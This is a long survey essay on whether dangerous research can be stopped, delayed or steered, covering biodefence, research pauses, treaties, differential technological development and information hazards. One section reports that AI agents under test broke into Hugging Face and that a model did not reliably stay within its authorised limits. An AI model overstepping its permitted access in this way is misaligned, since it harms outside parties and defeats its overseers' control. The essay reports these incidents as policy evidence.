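Joy knew of Drexler's active shields and rejected them. He wrote that the new technologies were too powerful for anyone to build a shield "in the time frame of interest", and that developing one would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He thought a nanotechnological immune system could attack the living world, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body.

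Kurzweil (2006) answered that people get autoimmune diseases but would not live long without an immune system. However, he supported part of Joy's case by conceding that Freitas's non-replicating defenders would work only in the early stages. He thought that as hostile machines became more intelligent, the defence would eventually have to replicate too. It would then have the property that made the threat so dangerous. The comparison with the body also understates the risk. An autoimmune disease kills one person, and the species survives because everyone else has a separate immune system. If a shield covering the whole planet malfunctioned, everyone would be exposed at once.

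Joy also objected that defence "has to be perfect". Defenders against biological attack would have to stop every virus, including unknown ones, and he considered that impossible. This is a good argument against relying on vaccines made for one virus at a time, but it is weaker against defences such as clean air, which work on many viruses without anyone having to identify them.

Joy's point about timing depends on forecasts, and one of them was wrong. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible would quite likely come within twenty years. It still has not come after more than twenty-five, so there has been more time to prepare a defence than he expected. Genetic engineering has advanced much faster.

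Joy himself soon began funding defence, and by 2006 his venture-capital firm had announced $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. In an interview that year, Huang (2006), *How much do we need to know?*, he said the world needed several antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid tests and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly. He also called it "really quite dangerous" that scientists kept publishing the genetic sequences of pathogens, and suggested using insurance to make the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006) records that he and Kurzweil wrote a newspaper editorial in 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The foundation, which backs relinquishment in some cases, lists both men as supporters of its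 BioShield proposal.

So Joy had come close to Kurzweil on biodefence and on publishing genomes, but they still differed over whether anyone could or should stop a whole line of research. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quotes Joy as saying in December 2003 that these technologies would not stop themselves and that people should "give the good guys a head start". A head start is a period when defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have, and a person can want one without believing that research will stop for ever.

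### Defence that has to work everywhere

A newer version of Joy's point about perfection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and advanced systems spread to many users, including terrorists. They argue that defensive technology could keep such a world safe, as Buterin hopes, only if it were effective in all relevant domains, which they call "a very strong requirement".

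Deterrence cannot make up for gaps in defences. Fear of retaliation may keep a government from using its weapons, but it won't stop a suicide terrorist, so defences must block each kind of weapon he might choose. Barnett and Scher think that some weapons, including biological ones, will be much easier to make than to defend against.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten kinds of weapon could cause a catastrophe, and that for each one there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody develops an adequate defence. An attacker who can choose among the ten will look for one without a defence, so all ten defences are needed. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten exist is only about 35 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would require about a 99 per cent chance of success for each defence.

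This is a reason not to rely on defence alone, but a single defence can still be useful. Stopping nine kinds of attack out of ten saves lives if some attackers can carry out only one of those nine. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology might avoid some of the risks.

Barnett and Scher's alternative also has to work almost everywhere. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical capacity to monitor and stop AI development, and eventually to use it for an international halt that might last for decades. If ten countries could each build the forbidden system, and each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all ten kept to it would again be 35 per cent. As with Buterin's soft pause, inspectors could at least look for the chips. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to achieve and would not be a complete strategy,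 and they rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium.

### Three meanings of "cannot be stopped"

The claim that technology cannot be stopped may mean that nobody can prevent a technology permanently, that nobody can delay it, or that nobody can change its direction, for instance by getting researchers to develop a safer version. Even if nobody can prevent a technology permanently, people may still be able to delay it.

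In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued against prohibition on the grounds that the parts of science and technology are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful ones (quoted in Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He said that attempts to keep military science apart from open science had worked for perhaps half a decade, which he saw as a reason for pessimism. But a five-year delay is useful if defenders need that long to make a vaccine or secure a computer network.

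John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had overlooked the ways society already restrains technology (*Don't Count Society Out*, 2001). Their main example is nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist predicted household atomic power and cars with reactors the size of a typewriter, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It ended up with about 100, because technical problems, public protest, regulation and competing fuel producers limited the industry's growth.

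Their other example, genetically modified crops, has held up less well. They said protesters, courts and customers had checked the technology within a few years, and quoted a supporter who declared food biotechnology dead. But by 2019 farmers were growing such crops on about 190 million hectares. Opposition kept the crops out of most European fields and probably slowed their spread, but did not stop it.

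*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds a list of things that the United States regulates heavily, from new drugs to hairdressing. It also argues that a ban can be narrow. Few people keep dozens of top AI chips in their garage, so governments could forbid the development of more capable AI and leave existing chatbots alone. The examples show that governments can slow things down, but most concern goods and services sold openly within one country. Unlicensed hairdressers still have to find customers, which makes them easier to catch than researchers in a secret laboratory. Bans on dangerous research are therefore a closer test of whether research can be halted.

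### Pauses by scientists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying genes for a toxin, drug resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the danger was better understood.

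The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but to keep holding off on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years when the expected harms did not appear.

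The pause ended after about seven months because its organisers had meant it to be temporary. It therefore shows that scientists can delay research and make it safer, but not that they can prevent it. The conditions were also favourable, since only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, many depended on the same funder, and nobody lost much by waiting.

A more recent call to give up research concerns mirror life. Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences and predators that control ordinary bacteria, because those defences and predators recognise molecules by their shape. They asked researchers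 not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

Unlike Joy, the signatories named a single thing that nobody should make, a mirror bacterium. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make long-lasting drugs. They were asking people to give up a plan rather than a working technology, since they thought the ability to build a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

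The call has been fairly well received. Scientists discussed it at a series of meetings in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Few researchers want to defend making a whole mirror organism. They disagree more about where to stop before that point, since some of the components would be useful in medicine but would also make a whole organism easier to build. The warning also publicised a possible weapon, but it came early enough that funders have time to act before anyone can build one.

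It is too soon to call this a success. A voluntary halt is easiest while nobody can do what it forbids, and this one will be tested when a well-equipped laboratory would need only a year or two to do it.

### A treaty and a secret programme

Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It allows research for protective purposes and has no inspectors.

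The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine enterprise that hid much of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned far more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the treaty came into force.

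The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States stopped its own, which is the best historical evidence for Kurzweil's argument that a ban drives work underground. The Soviet program was easy to hide behind vaccine research, which is legitimate and needs many of the same skills. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after he moved to the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped. Inspections might have shown each side what the other was doing, but attempts to add them to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the US government rejected the draft.

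The treaty still had some value. The American offensive programme did end, and no government now openly defends having biological weapons. The Soviet programme also depended on a large state with money, secrecy and control over its scientists. It shows that a treaty without inspections cannot stop such a state, but it is weaker evidence about whether a small group could carry on alone after governments, universities and companies had all stopped.

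Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the board of the Foresight Institute, thought that small groups could develop nanotechnology on small budgets. In an article quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanowar*, he and a co-author repeated Drexler's point about hidden laboratories and compared nanotechnology with the cruder forms of biological and chemical warfare. If he was right, Joy's proposal would leave terrorists with the most reason to continue the research. But nobody has achieved Drexler's kind of nanotechnology even with a large budget, so the claim that a small one would be enough looks doubtful, at least for that field.

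### Human cloning

The longest-lasting halt is in human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, and many countries later outlawed it. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced one but never offered proof.

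The law alone doesn't explain this. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Technical difficulty also matters, though less since Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. A scientist who tried to clone a person would risk deformed babies, prison in many countries and the end of their career, for very little gain. Cloning offers no military advantage, and couples who want children usually have other options.

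Restraint was weaker in human gene editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Most of his profession considered this unacceptable, but their disapproval did not stop him. A court later sent him to prison for three years, after the children had been born. One violation in gene editing affects a few people, but one involving a contagious virus could affect everyone.

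### Funding pauses for gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the disputed kind could make a dangerous virus spread more easily or kill more often. Supporters say the research helps identify threats and prepare vaccines. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work in January 2012, during a dispute over whether to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

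The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. Twenty-one projects halted, but officials then made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system for reviewing proposals one at a time.

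The pause was enforced through funding, which is simple to do but affects only researchers who accept the money. It did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. It ended because officials decided that some of the research was worth the danger under closer supervision, not because anyone had defied it.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding at home until the White House issued a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The NIH told its grant-holders to identify affected projects, and *Science* reported in July that the agency had suspended dozens of studies. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. In the meantime, scientists had to decide what counted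 as dangerous from a broad definition, which can stop work on a vaccine as easily as work on a more dangerous virus.

### The AI pauses of 2026

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company did. The companies chose the pauses of 2026 themselves, after their systems had caused trouble.

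In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI's rival Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, to last until the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

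These were real delays, and companies accepted them in a very competitive business. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Google announced a new leading model two days after the report about the shelved release. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

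Some company leaders asked for a slowdown that would cover everyone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinating the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to do so. President Trump refused, and the Associated Press quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The voluntary accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors. As of early October 2026, nobody outside the companies is enforcing a pause.

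### What a halt would cost

Halting research also means giving up its benefits. Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because science makes later generations richer and healthier. He weighs this against a "time of perils", a future period in which advances in biology let more people make engineered viruses and the yearly risk of catastrophe jumps. Faster science brings both the benefits and this period sooner.

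If civilisation is sure to survive, faster science is worthwhile in his model unless the new dangers cause extra deaths each year of more than about 0.15 per cent of the population, or about 12 million people in a world of eight billion. He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions, debated existential risks with specialists. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period.

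| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The specialists' figures imply a roughly 0.36 per cent chance of such a pandemic each year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the average pandemic of this kind would have to kill about 42 per cent of humanity to reach Clancy's break-even point. The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 0.06 per cent a year, which is too low to reach the break-even point even if every such pandemic killed everyone. These conversions are rough, but they show why ordinary catastrophes do not justify a general halt to research in Clancy's model.

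Extinction changes the answer, because it would also end everything that people might have achieved later. Clancy calculates that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters' estimate. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the long-term future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. If that threshold rises in proportion as the risk falls, it is about 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The two groups still disagreed widely after weeks of debate, and neither can check its forecast against past extinctions.

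The model concerns science as a whole, so it is a strong argument against stopping biology but a weak one against stopping a particular experiment. Giving up mirror bacteria sacrifices very little if research on mirror molecules continues. A narrower halt needs to do less good to be worthwhile, provided that people can separate the harmful work from the useful work. Von Neumann doubted that such a separation could last more than a decade.

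### Why delay can be worth having

A halt that eventually fails may still have been worthwhile if it delayed a dangerous discovery until a defence existed. Clancy gives the example of a philanthropist who speeds up science, which brings forward a discovery that lets individuals make powerful biological weapons. If the discovery had come later, advances in AI might already have produced a defence.

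This can be illustrated with the invented numbers from the earlier calculation. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and a dangerous discovery doubles each attacker's chance from 0.01 to 0.02. A better defence, which fails 20 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, will be ready in five years if work on it continues. Without a pause, the discovery happens immediately.

| Policy | Years in which attackers have the discovery but the better defence is not ready | Expected attacks in ten years |
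|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 | 0.70 |
| Three-year pause on the discovery, while defensive work continues | 2 | 0.55 |
| Three-year pause that also stops defensive work | 5 | 0.73 |
| Three-year pause that only the defenders obey | 8 | 0.88 |

The pause helps when defensive work continues, because it shortens the dangerous period from five years to two. If defensive work stops too, the same five dangerous years begin later, and the decade's total is slightly worse because the better defence is in use for less of it. The last row resembles the Soviet case, in which defenders made no progress while attackers continued their work.

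Even if no better defence is coming, a three-year pause lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.85. The yearly risk is lower during the pause, then returns to what it would have been without one. To lower it permanently, people would have to use the pause to develop better defences.

Reynolds feared the outcome in the third row. Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes his suggestion that dangerous uses might have the advantage early in nanotechnology's development, and that people could probably contain them once the technology matured. If so, Joy's limits might hold back the constructive uses and lengthen "the window of vulnerability". In a related argument from 2020, which Clancy summarises, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner reasoned that richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth might get humanity through the dangerous period sooner, even if each year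 of it were riskier.

Both arguments apply mainly to broad halts, which slow protective research as well as dangerous research. A pause on only the dangerous research avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which projects are dangerous, and the same laboratory may do both kinds of work. When the US government stopped gain-of-function research in 2014, it allowed exceptions for projects urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and almost half of the halted projects received one.

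## The case for selecting defences and restricting what is published

People who hold the middle position accept that somebody has to decide which projects are dangerous. Many of them agree with Drexler and Kurzweil that dangerous technology will eventually arrive, but they think it will do less harm if the protection is already in place.

### Changing the order of arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the claim of inevitability the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The online essay *Differential technological development* explains that the conjecture is compatible with trying to steer research, because it leaves open which capability people obtain first.

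In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, uses two alternative histories to illustrate why the order of inventions matters. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the great epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might already have had settlements beyond Earth when nuclear war became possible.

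In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had turned this idea into a policy called differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it. This neutral case is the break-even case in the earlier calculation.

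Bostrom applied the same reasoning to pairs of dangerous technologies. He argued that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, could shorten the dangerous period between the first hostile nanomachines and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe, so he preferred that superintelligence come first. Suppose each technology carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Facing both carries a 19 per cent risk, but if superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 10 per cent. However, if rushing to build superintelligence raises its own risk above 19 per cent, it is safer for nanotechnology to come first.

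Twenty years later, a group led by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink turned the policy into advice for funders and regulators. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, favour three kinds of technology:

- A **safety technology** changes the risky technology itself so that it does less harm. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks, known as permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use.
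- A **defensive technology** leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the damage it can do. An example is new encryption that a future quantum computer should be unable to break.
- A **substitute technology** provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The locks also show why timing matters within a single project. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented them, adopted them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late.

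Encryption that resists quantum computers has to be in use well before those computers exist, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. If messages must stay secret for twenty years and a quantum computer is fifteen years away, the new encryption was needed five years ago.

The policy requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude that both are sometimes possible. They became more cautious as they revised the paper. An early abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented the approach as a principle of responsible innovation, while the revised abstract calls it "one lens" among others. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, dropped the original name.

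Their leading example is low-emission energy. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent. This is good evidence that governments and buyers can speed up a technology they want, but weaker evidence about deliberate attack, because attackers, unlike coal plants, adapt.

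Efforts to slow technologies down have had fewer clear successes. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. One success is the international ban on blinding laser weapons, agreed in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle. None of the bans he examined was watertight, and he expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment. He therefore puts more effort into speeding up protection than into delaying the threat.

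### How true information does harm

After choosing the right defences, researchers must still decide what to publish about them. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides the theory behind most proposals for restricting publication. It catalogues ways that true information can cause harm, three of which matter most to people working on defence.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a capable developer may need only the idea or the news that somebody has made it work. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the most dangerous. Attackers have many options and limited time, so a good list of a country's worst weaknesses saves them much of the search, even if every item was already public.

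This weakens the common argument that "it was already published". A committee may remove every technical detail from a paper and still leave an idea hazard in the title. If it removes the idea too, colleagues may notice the gap and ask what was there. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who learns that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

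Bostrom also explains how a country can develop a weapon or tactic, have it copied by rivals, and then face it in war. The country can try to stay ahead by continuing to invent. But if secrets leak faster as its lead grows, a country that is already far ahead may gain little from going faster, and both sides will reach more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a country may do best to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead.

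The same reasoning applies to defensive research that involves inventing possible attacks. A laboratory that is ten years ahead of any terrorist has less reason to study the next weapon than one that is six months ahead. But it is hard for a laboratory to know how far ahead it is, because attackers don't publish their progress.

Bostrom thinks it is often best to ignore an information hazard, because the information does more good than harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. When a response is necessary, people can sometimes invest less in finding the information, so that they don't have to guard it later.

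### Discoveries that no shield could stop

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers what would happen if changing the order of discovery could not solve the problem. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

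In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but nobody knew this before physicists did the research. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* explains why such a world could not forget the discovery. Survivors would remember it and pass it on, and even if they did not, later physicists would find it again.

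The online post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces the definition of the hypothesis, under which devastation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people have such a wide range of motives that a few will want to cause mass destruction.

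A shield fails in this world because so many people could attack. Suppose that one in ten million of the world's eight billion people is both willing and able to use the weapon, which makes 800 attackers. If a shield independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each of them, there is still about a 55 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The shield would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts to reduce that chance to 10 per cent. A single successful attack might end civilisation if it released a sufficiently contagious and lethal virus, though not if it destroyed one city.

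Bostrom therefore turns to measures that act before an attack. Preventive policing would stop individuals while they were still preparing. In an extreme version, which he calls a high-tech panopticon, everyone would wear a device that recorded sound and video, and software would alert human monitors to suspicious behaviour. Global governance would restrain governments, for example if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever country struck first. He recognises that a tyrant could use such powers, and he presents them as what a vulnerable world would require, not as a programme to adopt at once.

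His argument depends on there being a black ball, and nobody knows whether there is one. The absence of disaster so far is weak evidence, since more dangerous technologies may still be undiscovered. But a worldwide surveillance system would do harm from its first day, and if the wrong people gained control of it, it might be impossible to remove. If no black ball exists, humanity would have taken that risk unnecessarily.

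The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen describes a similar concept in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap, simple procedure that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Some recipes would be dangerous only if they arrived before a defence. Others, which he calls dominant, would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. He thinks an easy way to make a large black hole is implausible, but some form of grey goo might qualify. He sees little protection against a dominant recipe except not developing the science that leads to it.

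Choosing better defences helps only against threats that some defence can stop. Against the rest, the middle position can only gain time, by keeping the method of attack from people who have not yet found it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning researchers may release a dangerous finding if each is free to publish. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. According to Sandberg, the curse arises when one agent acting alone can affect everyone, for example by revealing a secret. Each agent estimates imperfectly whether the action is a good idea. If it is a bad idea, the agent who most overestimates its value decides the outcome for everyone.

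Suppose ten groups have made the same dangerous discovery. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish, and they judge independently. The chance that any one group holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or about 65 per cent.

Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly publishing a dangerous finding. No group is careless, yet it is more likely than not that at least one will publish. With fifty groups, the chance is more than 99 per cent. To reduce it to 10 per cent with ten groups, each would have to make the mistake only about 1 per cent of the time.

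A vote helps much more than extra care. If at least six of the ten groups had to approve, the chance of publishing the dangerous finding would fall to about 0.015 per cent. Requiring all ten to approve would lower it further, but would let one mistaken group block a harmless finding. If each group had a 10 per cent chance of seeing a danger that wasn't there, unanimity would block a harmless finding 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.16 per cent under the six-vote rule.

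As with shared control of a shield, these figures assume that the groups judge independently, but groups that rely on the same mistaken study may all approve. A vote also requires every group to know that the others exist and to describe the finding to them, which spreads the information they are trying to contain. Finally, a group that loses the vote has to abide by the result.

Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing when the action is a good one. If ten independent funders each have only a 10 per cent chance of recognising a valuable defensive project, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one pays for it. He sees this as a reason to have many independent funders. However, one mistaken funder can also pay for a project that all the others rejected because it would help attackers. Independent funding is safest for projects such as air filters, where a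 mistake wastes money but teaches attackers almost nothing.

### Ways to restrict a finding, and their costs

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the roboticist Ludovic Righetti and the arms control researcher Vincent Boulanin treat openness as a scale from full publication to secrecy. They draw on the practice of other sciences because robotics has few rules of its own. They think closing off research indiscriminately would be very damaging. The choice among partial restrictions depends on what each one withholds and from whom.

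**Review before funding** takes place before the knowledge exists, so there is nothing to steal. Righetti and Boulanin describe a common method in which reviewers score the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 and multiply the two scores. This method suits drones better than pandemics, because an unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 3 = 3, the same as a likely nuisance, although the catastrophe might kill millions of times as many people. Early reviewers also have to guess what the research will find. If they wrongly reject a project, the defence comes late or never, and there is no finding for anyone to replicate. Funders can block whole lines of work this way, although a researcher with private money can proceed anyway.

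**Redaction** means publishing a paper without its most dangerous details. Other scientists learn of the result and can react to it, but they can't repeat the experiment, so mistakes may take longer to find. Defenders who need the missing details must work them out themselves or ask for them, which gives influence to whoever holds the full version. Redaction works best against people who could follow instructions but could not devise them. It is less effective against a well-equipped weapons programme, which may need only the idea.

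**Delayed publication** gives defenders a head start. Its value depends on what they do with the time, so it makes more sense to end the delay when a vaccine or repair is ready than on an arbitrary date. During the delay, outsiders cannot check the finding or improve the defence, and another group may publish first. Whoever sets the end date can keep postponing it. The harm can also outlast the delay. Since 1952 the US government has had a formal system for ordering inventors to keep sensitive patents secret, and Sandberg reports that such orders reduced later invention based on these patents even after the government lifted the orders.

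**Managed access** gives a dangerous tool, dataset or result only to vetted users. Only those users can replicate the work, and the vetters decide who may work in the field. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) notes that limiting access can also obstruct legitimate work. A capable laboratory in a poor country may find it harder than a famous university to prove that it is trustworthy.

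The number of laboratories given access is a compromise, because each additional one makes both a defence and a leak more likely. For example, each might have a 10 per cent chance of finding a defence within a year and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the result.

| Laboratories with access | Chance that at least one finds a defence | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
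| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

Going from one laboratory to ten adds 55 percentage points to the chance of a defence and about 9 to the chance of a leak. Going from ten to fifty adds about 34 and 30 percentage points, respectively. The early additions therefore raise the chance of a defence much more for each point of added leak risk, provided that the vetting picks laboratories that can contribute.

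**Releasing the defence without the attack** means publishing a vaccine, a filter design or a software patch but not the study that showed why it was necessary. Users get the protection quickly, but they have to trust the developer that it works against the hidden threat, because outsiders can't repeat the test. A developer could exaggerate the threat to sell the product. Sometimes the defence also reveals the attack, since a patch shows where the weakness was.

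In the earlier calculation, open research with a moderate defence raised the expected attacks per decade from 0.5 to 0.7. If redaction holds each attacker's chance of gaining the weapon to 0.0125 instead of 0.02, the total falls to 100 × 0.0125 × 0.35, or about 0.44, which is lower than it would be without the research. But if the lack of outside checking leaves a defence that fails 40 per cent of the time instead of 35, the total returns to 0.5, the same as without the research.

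How carefully researchers use these tools varies by field. Righetti and Boulanin report that bioRxiv and medRxiv, two websites where scientists post papers before peer review, screen submissions for biosecurity or health risks, while robotics has no comparable check. In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on computer processing of language. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77 per cent called misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. About a third took no steps to prevent it. Those who considered misuse did so mostly when choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submission, when the possible harm may be clearer. The sample was small and came almost entirely from Europe and North America.

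### Whether anyone can sort technologies in advance

All of this requires someone to recognise a dangerous result, and Nielsen doubts that people can do so reliably. He draws on von Neumann's argument that useful and harmful techniques cannot be kept apart. One of his own examples is the brain-computer interface, which some people recommend as protection against a hostile superintelligence. It might provide that protection and still give people new ways to harm one another. Similarly, research that makes an AI obey its owner prevents one kind of disaster but would offer little protection if the owner were a doomsday cult.

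Sorting is even harder if he is right about how dangerous knowledge develops. He thinks recipes for ruin come from ordinary science as well as from people looking for weapons. As scientists understand the world better, they reveal possibilities that nobody had suspected, and the resulting technology gives ordinary people more power. A few decades before the atomic bomb, almost nobody suspected it was possible. Even during the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, the US military chief of staff, predicted as an expert in explosives that it would never go off. To prevent the bomb, a review board would have had to stop basic physics long before anyone could explain how it might lead to a weapon.

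Censors have missed much more immediate uses. Sandberg cites the case of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in the 1960s studied how surfaces reflect radar. Soviet officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft.

Sandberg replies that judgement can be unreliable in general but good enough in particular cases. It was easy to foresee that making a virus more contagious would risk accidents and misuse, because the danger lies in the purpose of the experiment. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can learn from earlier versions. He adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer.

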